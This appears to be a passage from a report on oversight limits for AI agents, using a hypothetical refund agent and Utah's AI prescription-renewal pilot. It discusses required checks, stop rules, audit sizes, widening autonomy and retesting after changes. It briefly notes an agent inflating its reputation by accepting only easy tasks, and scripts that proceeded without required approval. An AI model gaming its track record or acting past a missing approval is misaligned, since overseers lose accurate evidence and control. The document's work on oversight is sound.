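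For the refund agent, the minimum checks might be a logged identity check, a refund no larger than the order, and a payment record that the shop can read. Ordinary software should enforce them. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Craft to Constitution* that a language model can't reliably enforce its own limits, so a separate program has to end a run that exceeds, say, a $5 spending limit. They call the amount an operator is willing to spend on such safeguards a "reliability budget", which depends on how much damage a failure would do. Some checks can be approximate and need little computation, while others need strict logic.

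Competition already encourages firms to check agents' work too little. Catalini and colleagues expect this pressure to grow because automation is quickly getting cheaper, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts make checking more expensive. An operator can resist the pressure by requiring some checks whenever the agent runs, so that a manager short of money can reduce the agent's scope but can't drop those checks.

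A required check must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that her agent was not allowed to make alone. An audit found that some scripts continued without approval when a required component was missing. The refund shop can test for this by disconnecting the payment record in a test system and confirming that refunds stop.

### Widening autonomy one class at a time

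An agent's good record with one kind of action is weak evidence that it can handle another. Jarmak notes that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords and security keys. She recommends keeping separate records for each class of action, widening authority one level at a time, and permanently requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. At the refund shop, success with small refunds wouldn't justify letting the agent pay large ones.

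Granting an agent more authority should require stronger evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level of autonomy, though the operator has to choose the numbers.

Jarmak cites an article by Priya C (2026) that suggests widening an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. No measurement supports this threshold, and careless review makes it easier to meet. The refund agent fails in 4% of runs, so it would pass even if reviewers corrected every failure, because they would still approve 96% of its proposals unchanged. If they noticed no failures, they would approve 100%. Jarmak recommends recording what reviewers changed and how each action eventually turned out, as well as whether they approved it.

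Utah's prescription pilot moves through three phases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that in Phase 1, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in Phase 3, clinicians check a random sample. The state can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks.

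Accounts of the first stage differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes it as the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 in Phase 2. Drug Topics (2026) reports 250 requests, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report of 250 prescriptions in each drug class. If the stage covered only 250 renewals in total and none contained an error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. But those renewals would average fewer than two for each of the 190 drugs, so a dangerous error with one drug could easily be missed.

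### What stops the agent

An operator should be able to stop a single run without shutting down the whole agent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, lists common reasons to end a run: the agent has used up its budget, required evidence is missing, a check has failed, observations keep contradicting one another, or the request exceeds the agent's authority. Tomašev and colleagues would let another agent retry a failed task if it is reversible. If a critical task can't be undone, they would stop it or call a person. They also propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its behaviour suddenly looks suspicious.

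The refund shop writes down four rules:

- A run stops and goes to a person if it fails any minimum check.
- The agent loses its email tool after one confirmed disclosure of a customer's details.
- All refunds stop if the monitor stops working, because the agent fails too often to make money without it.
- All refunds stop if an audit of 299 runs finds 12 or more silent failures, or if two audits in a row are undecided.

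Stopping the agent has to be affordable, or managers will hesitate to do it. The agent handles about 333 refunds a day, so each day without it costs the shop about $1,200 in lost gains, and the shop needs enough staff to process those refunds. The person responsible for the agent must also be able to stop it. Jarmak argues that nobody should be accountable for an outcome without the authority, information, tools and time to change it.

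### What to measure again after a change

A new model makes an agent's track record out of date, and Jarmak says new prompts and changes to the surrounding software do too. The amount of new testing depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the shop should measure again |
|---|---|
| The agent's model | Both failure rates for every class of action, and the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate |
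| The agent's prompt | Both failure rates for the actions it affects, and the catch rate, since new wording may make failures more convincing |
| A tool | Both failure rates for actions that use it, the tool's permissions, and whether runs stop when it is unavailable |
| The monitor's model, prompt or rules | The catch rate and the false-alarm rate |
| The returns policy or mix of customers | Failure rates for the new kinds of refund, and the rules that define a correct refund |

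The shop can limit its losses during the tests by sending only 1,000 of the month's refunds to the new version. Auditing 299 of the unflagged ones would test the same limit on silent failures with a tenth of the usual exposure. If the new version fails, the shop must be able to restore the old one. *The CASE Framework* recommends keeping numbered versions of prompts and policies for this purpose.

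### Limits used or proposed in four fields

Operators and researchers have set limits on agents in medicine, software, customer service and network management. In software, Jarmak describes her own system, in which a change had to score at least 850 out of 1,000 from an AI reviewer. One change passed with 950 on its sixth review, but she did not record how many defects got through. She also cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week. People still review these changes, but the report has no data on how closely they look or how many defects they miss.

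According to Bhati, the code-hosting site GitHub scans changes from coding agents for security flaws, unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords before the agent finalises them. GitHub says the same checks on its own agent have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. The catch rate can't be calculated from that count without knowing how many got through.

| Field | Limit or rule | Who set it | How they measure it | Does it count silent failures? |
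|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals | Full review, then random sampling; the state's letter gives no maximum failure rate or sampling rate | Utah regulators | Clinicians compare their decisions with the system's | Only those that clinicians recognise |
| Software operations | About 95% of proposals approved unchanged | Priya C, as a suggestion | Approval records | No |
| Code changes | At least 850 out of 1,000 | Jarmak, for her own system | An AI reviewer's score | No |
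| Code changes on GitHub | Required security scans; Bhati reports no maximum failure rate | GitHub | Automatic scans | No |
| Customer service | 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests | Bajaj, as a proposal | Observed failures | No |
| Network management | Stop conditions without a failure rate | A research survey | Records of each run | Only if a check detects them |

Utah's random sampling comes closest to a test for silent failures, but the pilot had not reached that stage by May 2026. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published scale of medical risk, rated every reported disagreement between the system and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. The update did not give the number of renewals, so readers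 can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious incidents.

Agreement between the system and a physician doesn't prove that either is right. A pharmacy's dispensing record lacks laboratory results and notes from recent appointments, according to the policy memorandum. If the physician also reads only that record, both could approve a drug that the patient's failing kidneys can no longer clear.

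### Whether matching human error rates is enough

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The regulators refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The underlying question is whether an AI system should have to match current practice or improve on it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records or speak to a clinician, without making either compulsory. It argued that requiring complete records would hold the system to a standard that many existing services don't meet, since most US states let pharmacists issue some emergency refills from dispensing history alone. Delay also does harm, and the office's memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. The office also gave reasons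 for requiring records: a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, an emergency doctor can examine them, and the pilot treats chronic illness, where missing records matter most.

Matching human performance can be a stricter standard than staying within a failure limit. The refund shop's staff make unnoticed errors in 0.5% of refunds, half the agent's silent failure rate and a quarter of the shop's limit. An agent can therefore save money while making more unnoticed mistakes than the people it replaces. The balance check would lower the agent's silent failure rate to 0.4%, slightly better than the staff's. But to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that advantage, the shop would need roughly 27,000 audits, more than the number of runs the agent completes in two months.

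Equal average error rates can also carry different risks. If staff handled all 10,000 refunds and made independent errors, they would make about 50 unnoticed errors a month, usually between 36 and 64. An agent could average the same 50 a month by making none for 19 months, then developing a fault that ruins 1,000 refunds in the twentieth. It would look better than the staff until that month, which would cost $200,000, more than three months of savings.

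Supporters of parity can reply that people share faults too, since a mistake in the returns manual could mislead the whole team. A repeated fault is also easier to find than scattered errors, and one repair may fix it everywhere. In the bad month, an audit of 299 unflagged runs would find about 31 failures. If the shop waits until the end of the month to do the audit, it loses the full $200,000. Spreading the 299 checks evenly, at about 70 a week, would almost certainly reveal the fault in the first week, after about 230 wrong refunds and $46,000 in losses.
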